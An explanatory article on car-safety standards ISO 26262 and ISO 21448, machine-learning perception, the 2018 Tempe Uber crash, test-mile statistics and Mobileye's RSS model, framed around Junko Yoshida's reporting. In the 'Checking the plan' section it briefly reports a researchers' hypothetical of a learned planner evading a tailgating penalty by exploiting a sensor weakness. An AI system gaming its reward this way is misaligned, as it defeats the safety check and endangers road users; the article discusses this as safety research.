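# Junko Yoshida on ISO 26262, SOTIF (ISO 21448) and machine-learning perception

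## Junko Yoshida and the two car-safety standards

Junko Yoshida is a technology journalist who has reported for years on the safety of self-driving cars. She has repeatedly asked whether the car industry's safety standards are adequate when neural networks, programs that learn from examples, handle perception and planning. The two most relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, while ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A network that overlooks a pedestrian has usually not malfunctioned, so the boundary between the two standards is important.

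Yoshida worked for 11 years at a Japanese consumer electronics company before becoming a journalist. She began writing for EE Times, a trade publication for electronics engineers, in 1990, according to InformationWeek's *Junko Yoshida*. Over three decades there she rose from Tokyo correspondent to bureau chief on the US West Coast and in Europe, then to editor-in-chief, according to her biography for the Embedded Vision Summit. In September 2021 she and Bolaji Ojo launched The Ojo-Yoshida Report, a subscription newsletter, with Yoshida as editor-in-chief and Ojo as managing editor and publisher. Its launch announcement lists the safety engineer Phil Koopman, now an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as a member of the advisory board. Yoshida left at the end of 2024 and went on to publish her own newsletter, Junko's Tech Probe. She and Koopman have produced the newsletter and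 podcast "Phil & Junko on AV Safety" since about March 2026, judging by Reletter's listing, *Phil & Junko on AV Safety*. Yoshida acknowledges in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* that Koopman had helped with her reporting for many years before that.

### ISO 26262: from a hazard to a line of code

In the same piece Yoshida describes the heart of safety engineering as "identifying hazards and mitigating them". ISO 26262 sets out a sequence for doing this, starting with the item, which Mohan (2018) defines in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* as the system or array of systems that implements a vehicle-level function. Engineers first write down what the item should do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or unintended behaviour, of the item "with respect to its design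 intent". All the later steps concern departures from that design.

The hazard analysis and risk assessment comes next. The team lists the ways the function could go wrong (acting too strongly, too late, without cause or not at all) and pairs each with a driving situation. It rates each pair, called a hazardous event, for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, the share of driving in which the situation occurs, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (the driver can easily deal with the hazard) to C3 (doing so is difficult or impossible). *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that the team rates the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. Nobody can therefore lower a rating by pointing to a safeguard that still has to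 be justified.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous development must be. The standard has a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of ten means ASIL D, nine means C, eight means B and seven means A. Below seven, the event is rated "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. For hazards that can kill (S3), the sums are as follows.

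| Exposure | C1 (driver usually copes) | C2 | C3 (driver can hardly cope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

One example is automatic emergency braking, which the European Union has required on newly registered cars since July 2024. The item is the chain from the forward sensors through a control unit to the brakes, and it is designed to brake hard when a collision is imminent. One possible malfunction is full braking when the road ahead is clear, say because a corrupted memory cell has produced a braking command. The situation is a motorway at 120 km/h with another car close behind. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The driver has perhaps a second to understand and override the braking, and the driver behind has no more than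 that to react, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to ten, which gives a grade of ASIL D.

None of those ratings is measured, though. A team that expects most following drivers to brake in time might settle on C2, which lowers the grade to C. If the same team counts only the minutes when another car is close behind, exposure might fall to E3, and the hazard ends up at B with no change to the car. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016), which includes unintended deceleration among its hazards, warns that dividing driving situations more finely could lower the ASIL, so it keeps them broad.

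The team then sets a safety goal, the top-level requirement, for each hazardous event with an ASIL. Here the goal could be that the system shall not brake harder than a set limit for longer than a set time unless a collision is imminent. Each goal takes the ASIL of its event, and if the team merges similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among them. The team then derives functional safety requirements, which state the safe behaviour without prescribing how to build it. An example would be a second, independent check of every braking command. Engineers assign each requirement to a part of the system and refine it into technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements, and finally code. The standard prescribes software methods according to the ASIL, such as automated analysis of the code for divisions by zero and faulty memory references, but sets no target failure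 rate for software. Each test traces back to a requirement and each requirement to a goal, so an assessor can trace a line of code to the hazard it addresses.

The method suits cars with an attentive driver very well. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) show why with the example of lane-keeping assistance in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system. (Industry practice numbers driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road; at Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request; at Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't need the driver as a fallback.) A driver cannot control a violent jerk of the steering wheel even with both hands on it, so the jerk rates ASIL D. A simple cap on steering force prevents it without any knowledge of the road. The remaining hazard is a gentle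 drift out of the lane, which usually rates QM because the driver can correct it.

From Level 3 upwards, that division of labour no longer works. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the controllability rating generally rises to C3, because the person in the car may not be able to control it at all. Capping the steering force doesn't help a car that has to steer sharply around an obstacle by itself. The strict grades then apply to the components that detect the obstacle and decide how to respond, which in current cars are often neural networks.

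### ISO 21448: a hazard with no fault in it

A poor design can pass ISO 26262 because the standard judges a car against its own design. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If the item definition does not require the car to slow down for a bad road surface, then a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, and the analysis yields no safety requirement about potholes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, states in its introduction that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it.

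ISO 21448 therefore starts a step earlier, with the intended function itself. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification, as with the potholes, or elements that cannot perform well enough. An insufficiency may lie dormant for years until a triggering condition, some circumstance of the driving scenario, turns it into hazardous behaviour.

For example, a car with a single forward camera is driving west on an autumn evening, with the sun just above the road. A pedestrian steps off the kerb, but glare hides them from the camera. The software does not detect the pedestrian, so the car does not brake. Afterwards, a technician finds no fault in the camera, and the software ran as written. With a new camera of the same type, the car would fail in the same way the next evening.

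The intended function here is to brake for pedestrians. The functional insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to render very bright and very dark areas in one image, the triggering condition is the low sun, and the hazardous behaviour is the failure to brake. If moisture had shorted a connector in the camera, the pedestrian would be in the same danger, but the cause would be a fault and ISO 26262 would apply. ISO concedes, however, that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault (a mistake built into every copy of the product). It says the separate standard is justified because the remedies differ.

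For the low sun, for example, engineers can modify the system, perhaps by adding a radar, which glare does not affect. They can have the car hand control back to the driver. Or they can restrict the function, usually by narrowing its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. BMW's Level 3 system has a very narrow domain, since it drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

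Some risk remains after all of this, and the developer must show that it is acceptable. For rating the risk of a hazard, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes, so the same ideas of severity, exposure and controllability apply. But an ASIL sets how carefully engineers must build a part, and the sun can still blind a carefully built camera. ISO 21448 therefore calls for an acceptance criterion, which may be a number. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft issued for comment, suggests using traffic statistics to derive a tolerable accident rate per kilometre. It also allows comparisons. For example, an unnecessary tug from a lane-keeping system may be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind.

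Invented figures can illustrate the calculation for the low sun. If the car meets a pedestrian in its path against a low sun once in 10,000 hours of driving, the software misses one such pedestrian in 100, and half of the misses end in injury, the result is one injury in two million hours. The developer compares that rate with the criterion. Each factor needs evidence, and the miss rate is the hardest to establish because it depends on how a perception system behaves in conditions that test drivers seldom meet. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a criterion for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues object that the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that". They are promoting their own framework, but BMW did take that framework through regulatory approval.

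The motorway example falls under both standards. Emergency braking can activate on an empty road because a memory cell is corrupted or because the software mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry. The driver behind faces the same hazard either way. In the second case there is no defect to repair, and making the system less likely to brake would also make it miss more real obstacles. ISO devoted part of an annex in the draft to this problem, with an example of how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false activations.

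### What the networks see and decide

A perception network takes in raw measurements from a car's sensors. Cameras supply grids of numbers for brightness and colour many times a second; radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, add reflections and their range. The network outputs a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead or a lorry in the next lane, typically each with a type, a position and a confidence score. It learns to separate pedestrians from lamp posts from examples, without a rule written by an engineer. Engineers gather many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal values, often many millions of them, until its output closely matches the marks. The training data thus serve as the working definition of "pedestrian". Engineers also choose how confident the network must be before the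 car reacts, and a lower threshold means fewer missed people but more braking for shadows. A single missed image rarely matters because the next one follows at once, but a run of misses as the car approaches a person can be fatal.

Planning starts from that list of objects, together with the route, usually a map, and the car's own speed. The planner predicts where everyone else is going and picks a path and a speed, which the controls turn into steering and braking. Some developers write the planner as explicit rules, and some train networks for parts of it. In an end-to-end system, one network goes more or less directly from sensor data to a driving decision, so there may be no list of objects for an engineer to check. Planning can also go wrong when the car has placed every object correctly. The car can still pull out into a gap that is too small, or stop where no human driver would expect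 it to. ISO lists unexpected decisions by an algorithm and "divergent human expectations" among the causes of hazardous behaviour without a fault.

Both standards apply to such a network at once. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a flipped bit in the chip that runs it, while ISO 21448 covers cases where the network runs without a fault but misses a pedestrian. Werling and colleagues argue that handling perception under ISO 26262 alone is a problem because the standard works on the principle that developers resolve every error they find. They give the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre in the distance. No current perception system can meet this requirement with certainty, and thorough testing will always find violations. Developers can make these rarer but cannot eliminate them.

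### Dates and scope

ISO published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. In 2019 it published ISO/PAS 21448 as a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022.

ISO aimed the 2019 document mainly at driver assistance and emergency functions, where a human still watches the road. According to its foreword, the 2022 edition extends the scope to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on monitoring cars after customers have begun to use them. Machine learning also became more prominent. The 2021 draft mentioned it in the introduction and an annex but had no entry for it in the table of hazard causes. The published table lists "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" and assigns them to ISO 21448.

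ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse by the driver, and established systems such as airbags and stability control, for which trusted methods already exist. It does cover foreseeable misuse, including a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention. More detailed guidance on machine learning came only in December 2024, in a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800. In *Defining Safe Enough for AVs*, Koopman and Yoshida count conformance to standards as part of acceptable safety, but point out that the car industry does not require it, so carmakers have some freedom to ignore all of these documents.

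## Cars that fail without a fault, and situations nobody foresaw

On 5 March 2019 EE Times published Yoshida's *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, a report from Paris on why the developers of ISO 26262 were working on a second standard. Yoshida wrote that a car with hardware that complies with ISO 26262 and software without bugs "could still fail in some instances". Engineers now start from this premise, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) mentions it as background.

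Riccardo Mariani, then Intel's chief functional safety technologist, told Yoshida, "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough" to guarantee safety. He cited "the Uber accident and other events in which autonomous-driving technologies were misbehaving". According to the University of Bologna's *Architecting Autonomous Driving Systems with AI*, Mariani led the work on the standard's semiconductor part and had earlier co-founded Yogitech, a functional safety company.

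But Mariani's employer, Intel, stood to gain if people thought the existing standards fell short, because it had a safety model to promote. It owned Mobileye, which develops processors for driver assistance and self-driving cars and, as EE Times China recounts, had begun devising its own model. Jack Weast (2019), who handled autonomous-vehicle standards there, described ISO 26262 in a June 2019 slide presentation as "essential, but not the full picture" and SOTIF as "open to interpretation". Still, Mariani had helped write ISO 26262, so he had little reason to belittle it.

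Yoshida also interviewed Kurt Shuler, vice president of marketing at Arteris, which sells the on-chip networks that connect the parts of a processor. Arteris markets its products to chipmakers that need ISO 26262 compliance, so it benefits when carmakers take safety standards seriously. It put part of the article on its website the next day. Shuler recalled a "close vote" at the ISO 26262 meeting that decided to make SOTIF a separate standard, and said sceptics had questioned the need for it. The committee had first planned SOTIF as Part 14 of ISO 26262, according to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*.

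The sceptics had a reasonable argument, since ISO concedes that one could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault. The committee's make-up may also help explain the split. Shuler described a group with veterans of automotive electronics, newcomers such as Tesla and Waymo, and, in between, traditional carmakers and suppliers from slower, highly regulated markets.

Shuler called SOTIF "a way to think about safety". He said it was useful and necessary, but "is it sufficient? No." He spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", terms he admitted were those of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Taking Self-Driving Safety Standards Beyond ISO 26262*, Shuler argued that standards for autonomous vehicles must evolve "beyond pass/fail checklists". Mariani claimed that cars can fail without a fault, while Shuler claimed that even a standard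 written for such failures leaves something out.

### The Tempe crash

The accident Mariani cited happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

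| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
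| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed the system to account for jaywalkers.

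When the software finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for a second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. So Mariani was right to cite the crash as a failure without a malfunction.

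The crash was also a failure of supervision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

Neither of the two standards strictly applied, because both cover series-production vehicles and this was a prototype. ISO had not yet published even the preliminary version of SOTIF. But one can still ask what engineers would have found by following the standards, and how much that would have helped.

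An ISO 26262 analysis would probably have missed the unstable classification, the discarded positions and the failure to account for jaywalkers, since in each case the software did what Uber had designed it to do. It might even have supported the one-second delay, because unintended hard braking can be rated ASIL D, the strictest grade, and a pause to check for false alarms makes such braking less likely.

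ISO 26262 would have been more useful when Uber decided to switch off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two companies had technical reasons for this, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. The standard requires engineers who modify an existing system to analyse the effects of the change. That analysis should have shown that the car was losing a layer of protection. In simulations that Volvo ran after the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

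ISO 26262 also requires a safety culture and a safety manager. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job.

An ISO 21448 analysis would have addressed the driving software directly. The software's failure to allow for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification and its unstable classification was a performance limit, so both were functional insufficiencies. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The remedies did not need new science. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for jaywalking and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

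The operator's inattention also falls within ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies simulating jaywalkers, so it knew of the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it. Handing control to a human is one of the standard's remedies, but Uber would have struggled to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. It had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras facing the operators.

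Tempe is therefore good evidence for Mariani's claim but much weaker evidence for Shuler's. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company already knew that a pedestrian in the road was a hazard, though perhaps nobody there had predicted that a bicycle would make the software keep changing its classification and erase the woman's path.

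### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether the car would behave hazardously in them. Ansys's *What is SOTIF* describes the aim as reducing the number of unknown and unsafe situations, mainly by making them known.

Suppose a car that stops for red lights comes up behind a lorry on the motorway carrying traffic lights, one of which reflects the sun and looks red. If the car would brake hard and nobody on the team has thought of such a lorry, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. Once someone thinks of it, it becomes known and hazardous. If the engineers then teach the system to ignore lights that move with the traffic, it becomes known and not hazardous. If the car had ignored the lights from the start and nobody had considered the case, the scenario would have been unknown and not hazardous. These labels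 apply to a particular version of a particular car, so a software update can make an old scenario hazardous again.

Engineers often call such a lorry an edge case, meaning a rare or surprising situation that the design or the training data did not cover. Edge cases only partly overlap with unknown hazardous scenarios, because a team may have already dealt with a rare situation, and an everyday one can be hazardous for a reason nobody has noticed.

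The standard's activities address different areas. In the analysis, engineers examine the sensors, the algorithms and the likely misuses for anything that could trigger hazardous behaviour. Each trigger they identify moves a scenario out of the unknown area without road testing. They then change the system, or restrict where and when it operates, which shrinks the known hazardous area.

Verification tests the system in known scenarios and shows whether those changes worked. It reduces the unknown area only when a test happens to go wrong in a way nobody expected. Validation searches the unknown area deliberately. BSI's *Driving safety forward* describes it as covering enough of the intended operating environment "to discover unknown triggering conditions". Developers use long road tests and varied simulations for this, and feed whatever they find back into the analysis. Dennis Müller, an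 engineer at Porsche Engineering, describes the whole process as a loop that ends only when the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers must still decide when to stop testing. A team can't count the hazardous scenarios it hasn't discovered, and a month of testing without a surprise may mean that few are left, or that the test cars drove where those scenarios don't occur. ISO therefore has developers set validation targets, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and use them to argue that the risk is acceptable.

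### What a test mile can show

If one kind of event, such as a fatal crash, happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without the event, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly, the software must also stay the same throughout, and no developer would go that long without changing it.

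Finding unknown hazards is a different problem, because there may be very many kinds. Suppose a car has 1,000 types of hazard that its developers don't know about, and it meets each type once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets some hazard about every 10,000 miles. If the developers drive 10 million test miles, each type has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of never turning up, so about 370 types remain unseen. Even if the developers fix all the others perfectly, the car will meet a hazard about every 27,000 miles. A fleet that covers a million miles a week would meet about 37 a week. Most would probably end without injury, but the car would behave dangerously each time.

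More testing helps a great deal in this example, but that assumes every type is equally common. Suppose instead that there are 100,000 types and the car meets each once in a billion miles. It still meets a hazard every 10,000 miles at the start, but testing and fixing now achieve very little.

| Test miles, with every hazard found then fixed | Miles between hazards: 1,000 types | Miles between hazards: 100,000 rarer types |
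|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 10,100 |
| 50 million | 1.5 million | 10,500 |

The test cars would run into trouble about 1,000 times in the first 10 million miles in either case, but the developers could tell which situation they were in by checking how many types of incident had repeated. With 1,000 types, about 370 would have occurred exactly once and about 260 more than once. With the rarer types, almost every incident would be of a new type.

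Statisticians use this pattern to estimate the rate of types they have not yet seen, with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They divide the number of types seen exactly once by the miles driven to get the expected rate of unseen types. In the first example that is about 370 in 10 million miles, or one every 27,000 miles, which matches the direct calculation. But the method requires test miles that resemble customers' driving and were all driven on one version of the software. Someone also has to decide when two incidents belong to the same type. If the fixes introduce new hazards, the estimate is too low.

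### Ways to find hazards without driving every mile

Developers supplement test miles with simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and change the weather, the speeds and the angle of a pedestrian's path without endangering anyone. Simulation is very good for exploring known scenarios, and odd combinations can expose new ones. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in. One limit Weast lists is that "we cannot provably simulate the Real World". Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so it could show when the brakes would have responded but could not have exposed a weakness in the sensors.

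Scenario catalogues let one team learn from situations others have encountered. The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists a standard for scenario-based testing and several national databases of road accidents. But such databases mostly record situations in which human drivers failed, and a machine can fail in others. For example, it can classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, which few people would do. Weast also warns that a fixed list of scenarios encourages companies to develop their systems to pass the test.

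Restricting the operational design domain directly reduces the number of hazards. BMW's traffic-jam system never has to deal with a junction or a car doing 120 km/h, so its engineers have far fewer types of hazard to find. This is probably the most dependable of the replies, but a small domain can still contain surprises. Uber's system worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance, but pedestrians could still walk into the road.

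Developers can use field monitoring to look for what they missed before release, and a large fleet soon covers more miles than any test programme. One car's near miss can lead to a fix for every car. But other road users are exposed to the hazard while the developer is still finding it, and the company learns nothing from a near miss that nobody notices.

Suppose a driverless taxi drives into a stretch of freeway that is closed for roadworks, and the company responds by suspending all its freeway rides. Roadworks are among the first things a developer would list, so this doesn't clearly belong among the situations nobody foresaw. The engineers may have known that closures were hazardous and trusted a remedy that didn't work well enough, in which case the weakness lay in verification. Or they may have prepared for closures in general and missed some detail of this one, such as the arrangement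 of the cones, which would make it an unknown triggering condition inside a familiar scenario. An outsider who sees only the car among the cones cannot tell which happened. Suspending the rides narrows the operational design domain, which is a remedy from ISO 21448, but here it comes only after the car has made its mistake on a public freeway.

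## Testing neural networks that see and plan

When a developer discovers a new hazard, engineers have to change the software and then show that the change worked. For hand-written code, they can follow the V model in ISO 26262, which goes from requirements to code to tests. Following it requires a complete requirement at the start, and nobody has managed to write one for recognising a pedestrian.

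Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair, and a longer list of rules will still miss some pedestrians and wrongly include some statues. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up an earlier argument that rules can only partly capture such categories and that examples are also needed. If that is right, perception may require machine learning.

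Training data are a poor replacement for the missing requirement because they cover only the images they contain, whereas a rule such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres" covers infinitely many situations. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the network may learn incidental details of the images, that dangerous situations may be too rare in the data, and that the world may change until the data no longer represent it. Training does not count as verification either, because it only fits the network to its examples.

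Reviewers can also read an ordinary program and find the line that decides when to brake, but a neural network spreads that decision over millions of numbers they can't interpret by reading. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if the network were readable, a reviewer could notice bad logic even without a specification, since every human is an expert on pedestrians.

Testing proves less about a neural network than it does about code. If a program brakes correctly at 19 metres and correctly does not brake at 21, an engineer can read the code to check that it behaves properly at other distances. A network that detects a person at 30 and 40 metres may still miss the same person at 35. Retraining on slightly different data can also produce a network with a very different internal structure, so the old test results can't be relied on for the new network.

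### The clause-by-clause analysis

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reviewed the ten parts of the standard's first edition and found five areas where machine learning needs different treatment. One was hazard analysis, and the other four were in software development.

The software part of ISO 26262 specifies 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to machine learning, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. Some work unchanged, including boundary-value tests and fault injection, in which engineers break links in the network or alter its values at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower ASILs, so they help least with the worst hazards.

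In their follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and assessed how many would still apply given each obstacle separately. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
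| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually has both problems, so its true position is probably worse than either row.

In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 accept partial specifications where complete ones are impossible. If a specification limits pedestrians to under nine feet tall, for instance, software can discard taller objects that the network labels as pedestrians. This removes false alarms but can't find a person the network has missed. They also recommended that the standard require specifications for training sets and measures of their coverage. Because better data alone would probably not make errors rare enough for a high ASIL, they wanted safeguards around the network, such as a second recogniser trained on different data.

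They also wanted a broader definition of "hazard" that included harm without a malfunction, such as a driver growing complacent because the assistance seems so capable. ISO dealt with much of this in ISO 21448 (SOTIF) instead. But Salay and Czarnecki observed that the SOTIF draft handled performance limits mainly through hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing. It had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software.

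### Accuracy and robustness

The trade press was soon covering the reliability of machine learning too. *Is AI Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2019), a story datelined Tokyo, 31 January 2019, warned readers against choosing an AI model for its accuracy alone. It probably came from EE Times, because Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher, lists EE Times coverage of two papers that match the ones the story describes. The surviving copy, on Design & Reuse, is incomplete and has no byline, so the story cannot safely be credited to Yoshida.

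Between 2010 and 2017, the accuracy of classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 71.8% to 97.3%. In 2018, researchers from IBM, the University of California at Davis, MIT and JD AI Research attacked 18 of these classifiers with slightly altered images and measured how large an alteration it took to change a model's classification.

Chen, one of the researchers, summarises the result in a slide presentation as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Smaller alterations were generally enough to make the more accurate models fail. The size of the alteration needed fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of the errors reduced robustness by about the same amount. A model's architecture mattered more than its size.

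This is only indirect evidence about cars. The researchers deliberately searched for the worst alteration, whereas the effects of low sun aren't chosen to cause errors, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. The models also classified single photographs. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a correct answer on one image guarantees a correct answer on a nearly identical one.

One of the two newer papers described a partial remedy called CNN-Cert. For a given image, the method calculates a limit below which no alteration can change the network's answer. This guarantee covers small changes to images that engineers already have, so it doesn't cover fog, which changes almost every pixel by a lot.

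In a June 2025 article, Yoshida wrote about the automatic emergency braking tests that carmakers face, including tests of braking for pedestrians. According to the article's summary, Bosch had shown that a conventional combination of sensors could potentially pass with the help of "domain-specific AI". That would be useful, since cheaper sensors can go into more cars. But passing a fixed set of tests gives little indication of how often the same network misses people elsewhere.

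### Frames and encounters

Even with a very large test, engineers can overlook a dangerous weakness if they average over the wrong thing. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10^20, so no fleet would ever see it happen.

Now suppose that a triggering condition such as low sun blinds the detector throughout one encounter in 10,000. The rate of dangerous encounters rises by a factor of 10^16, to one in 10,000, but the average miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.0099%.

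A test of 30,000 encounters, or 300,000 frames, would not reveal the difference in the average. Without any blinding, the detector would miss about 3,000 frames, and chance would typically shift that figure by about 55 either way. Three blinded encounters would add only 30 missed frames. But an engineer who searched the same recordings for people missed from start to finish would expect to find those three encounters.

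Real detectors fall somewhere between the two cases because consecutive frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster. Koopman and Yoshida apply a similar idea to the whole vehicle, arguing that acceptable safety requires good overall statistics and no "risk hot spots", and that developers must avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A vehicle could have an excellent average even if most of the blinded encounters involved wheelchair users.

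The second recogniser that Salay and colleagues proposed helps only if it fails on different occasions from the first. If each recogniser fails once in 10,000 encounters, independently of the other, both fail together once in 100 million. But if both use the same camera, sun glare can blind both at once. If the second fails in half of the encounters in which the first fails, both fail together once in 20,000, which is only a twofold improvement over a single recogniser.

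### Checking the plan

The planner needs safeguards too. Salay and colleagues describe how a planner that learns from rewards might avoid the penalty for tailgating by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it never detects how close it is to other cars. They suggest limiting the learned part to a "safety envelope", a set of known safe behaviours.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Mobileye devised and Intel promoted, is an envelope of this kind. One of its rules sets the minimum gap to the car ahead:

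d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *ρ* is the response time. The car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

With both cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the gap must be at least 39 metres. If the car ahead could brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum gap would be 50 metres. The proof that the rule prevents a rear-end collision is valid in both cases, but the guarantee applies only if the assumptions are true. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models need to consider, but doesn't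 specify their values. The rule also depends on perception, because the car can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected.

End-to-end systems make this kind of check harder because they may not produce a list of objects from which to measure a gap. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage the use of such systems. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components that engineers can develop and examine separately, but any such structure in an end-to-end network emerges during training and may change the next time the network is trained. The researchers also cited work showing that end-to-end networks sometimes need exponentially more training data.

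The industry has nonetheless moved toward end-to-end systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the shift through recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, Rivian's platform and commercial robotaxis. Waymo is the prominent holdout. In 2025 Yoshida's newsletter published *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, on whether Waymo was about to switch too. Koopman had heard speculation but did not know. He suspected strong technical and organisational pressure to switch, and said the question was "more likely to be when, rather than if". Waymo's researchers had already published an end-to-end model called EMMA, but a spokesperson told the newsletter that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale.

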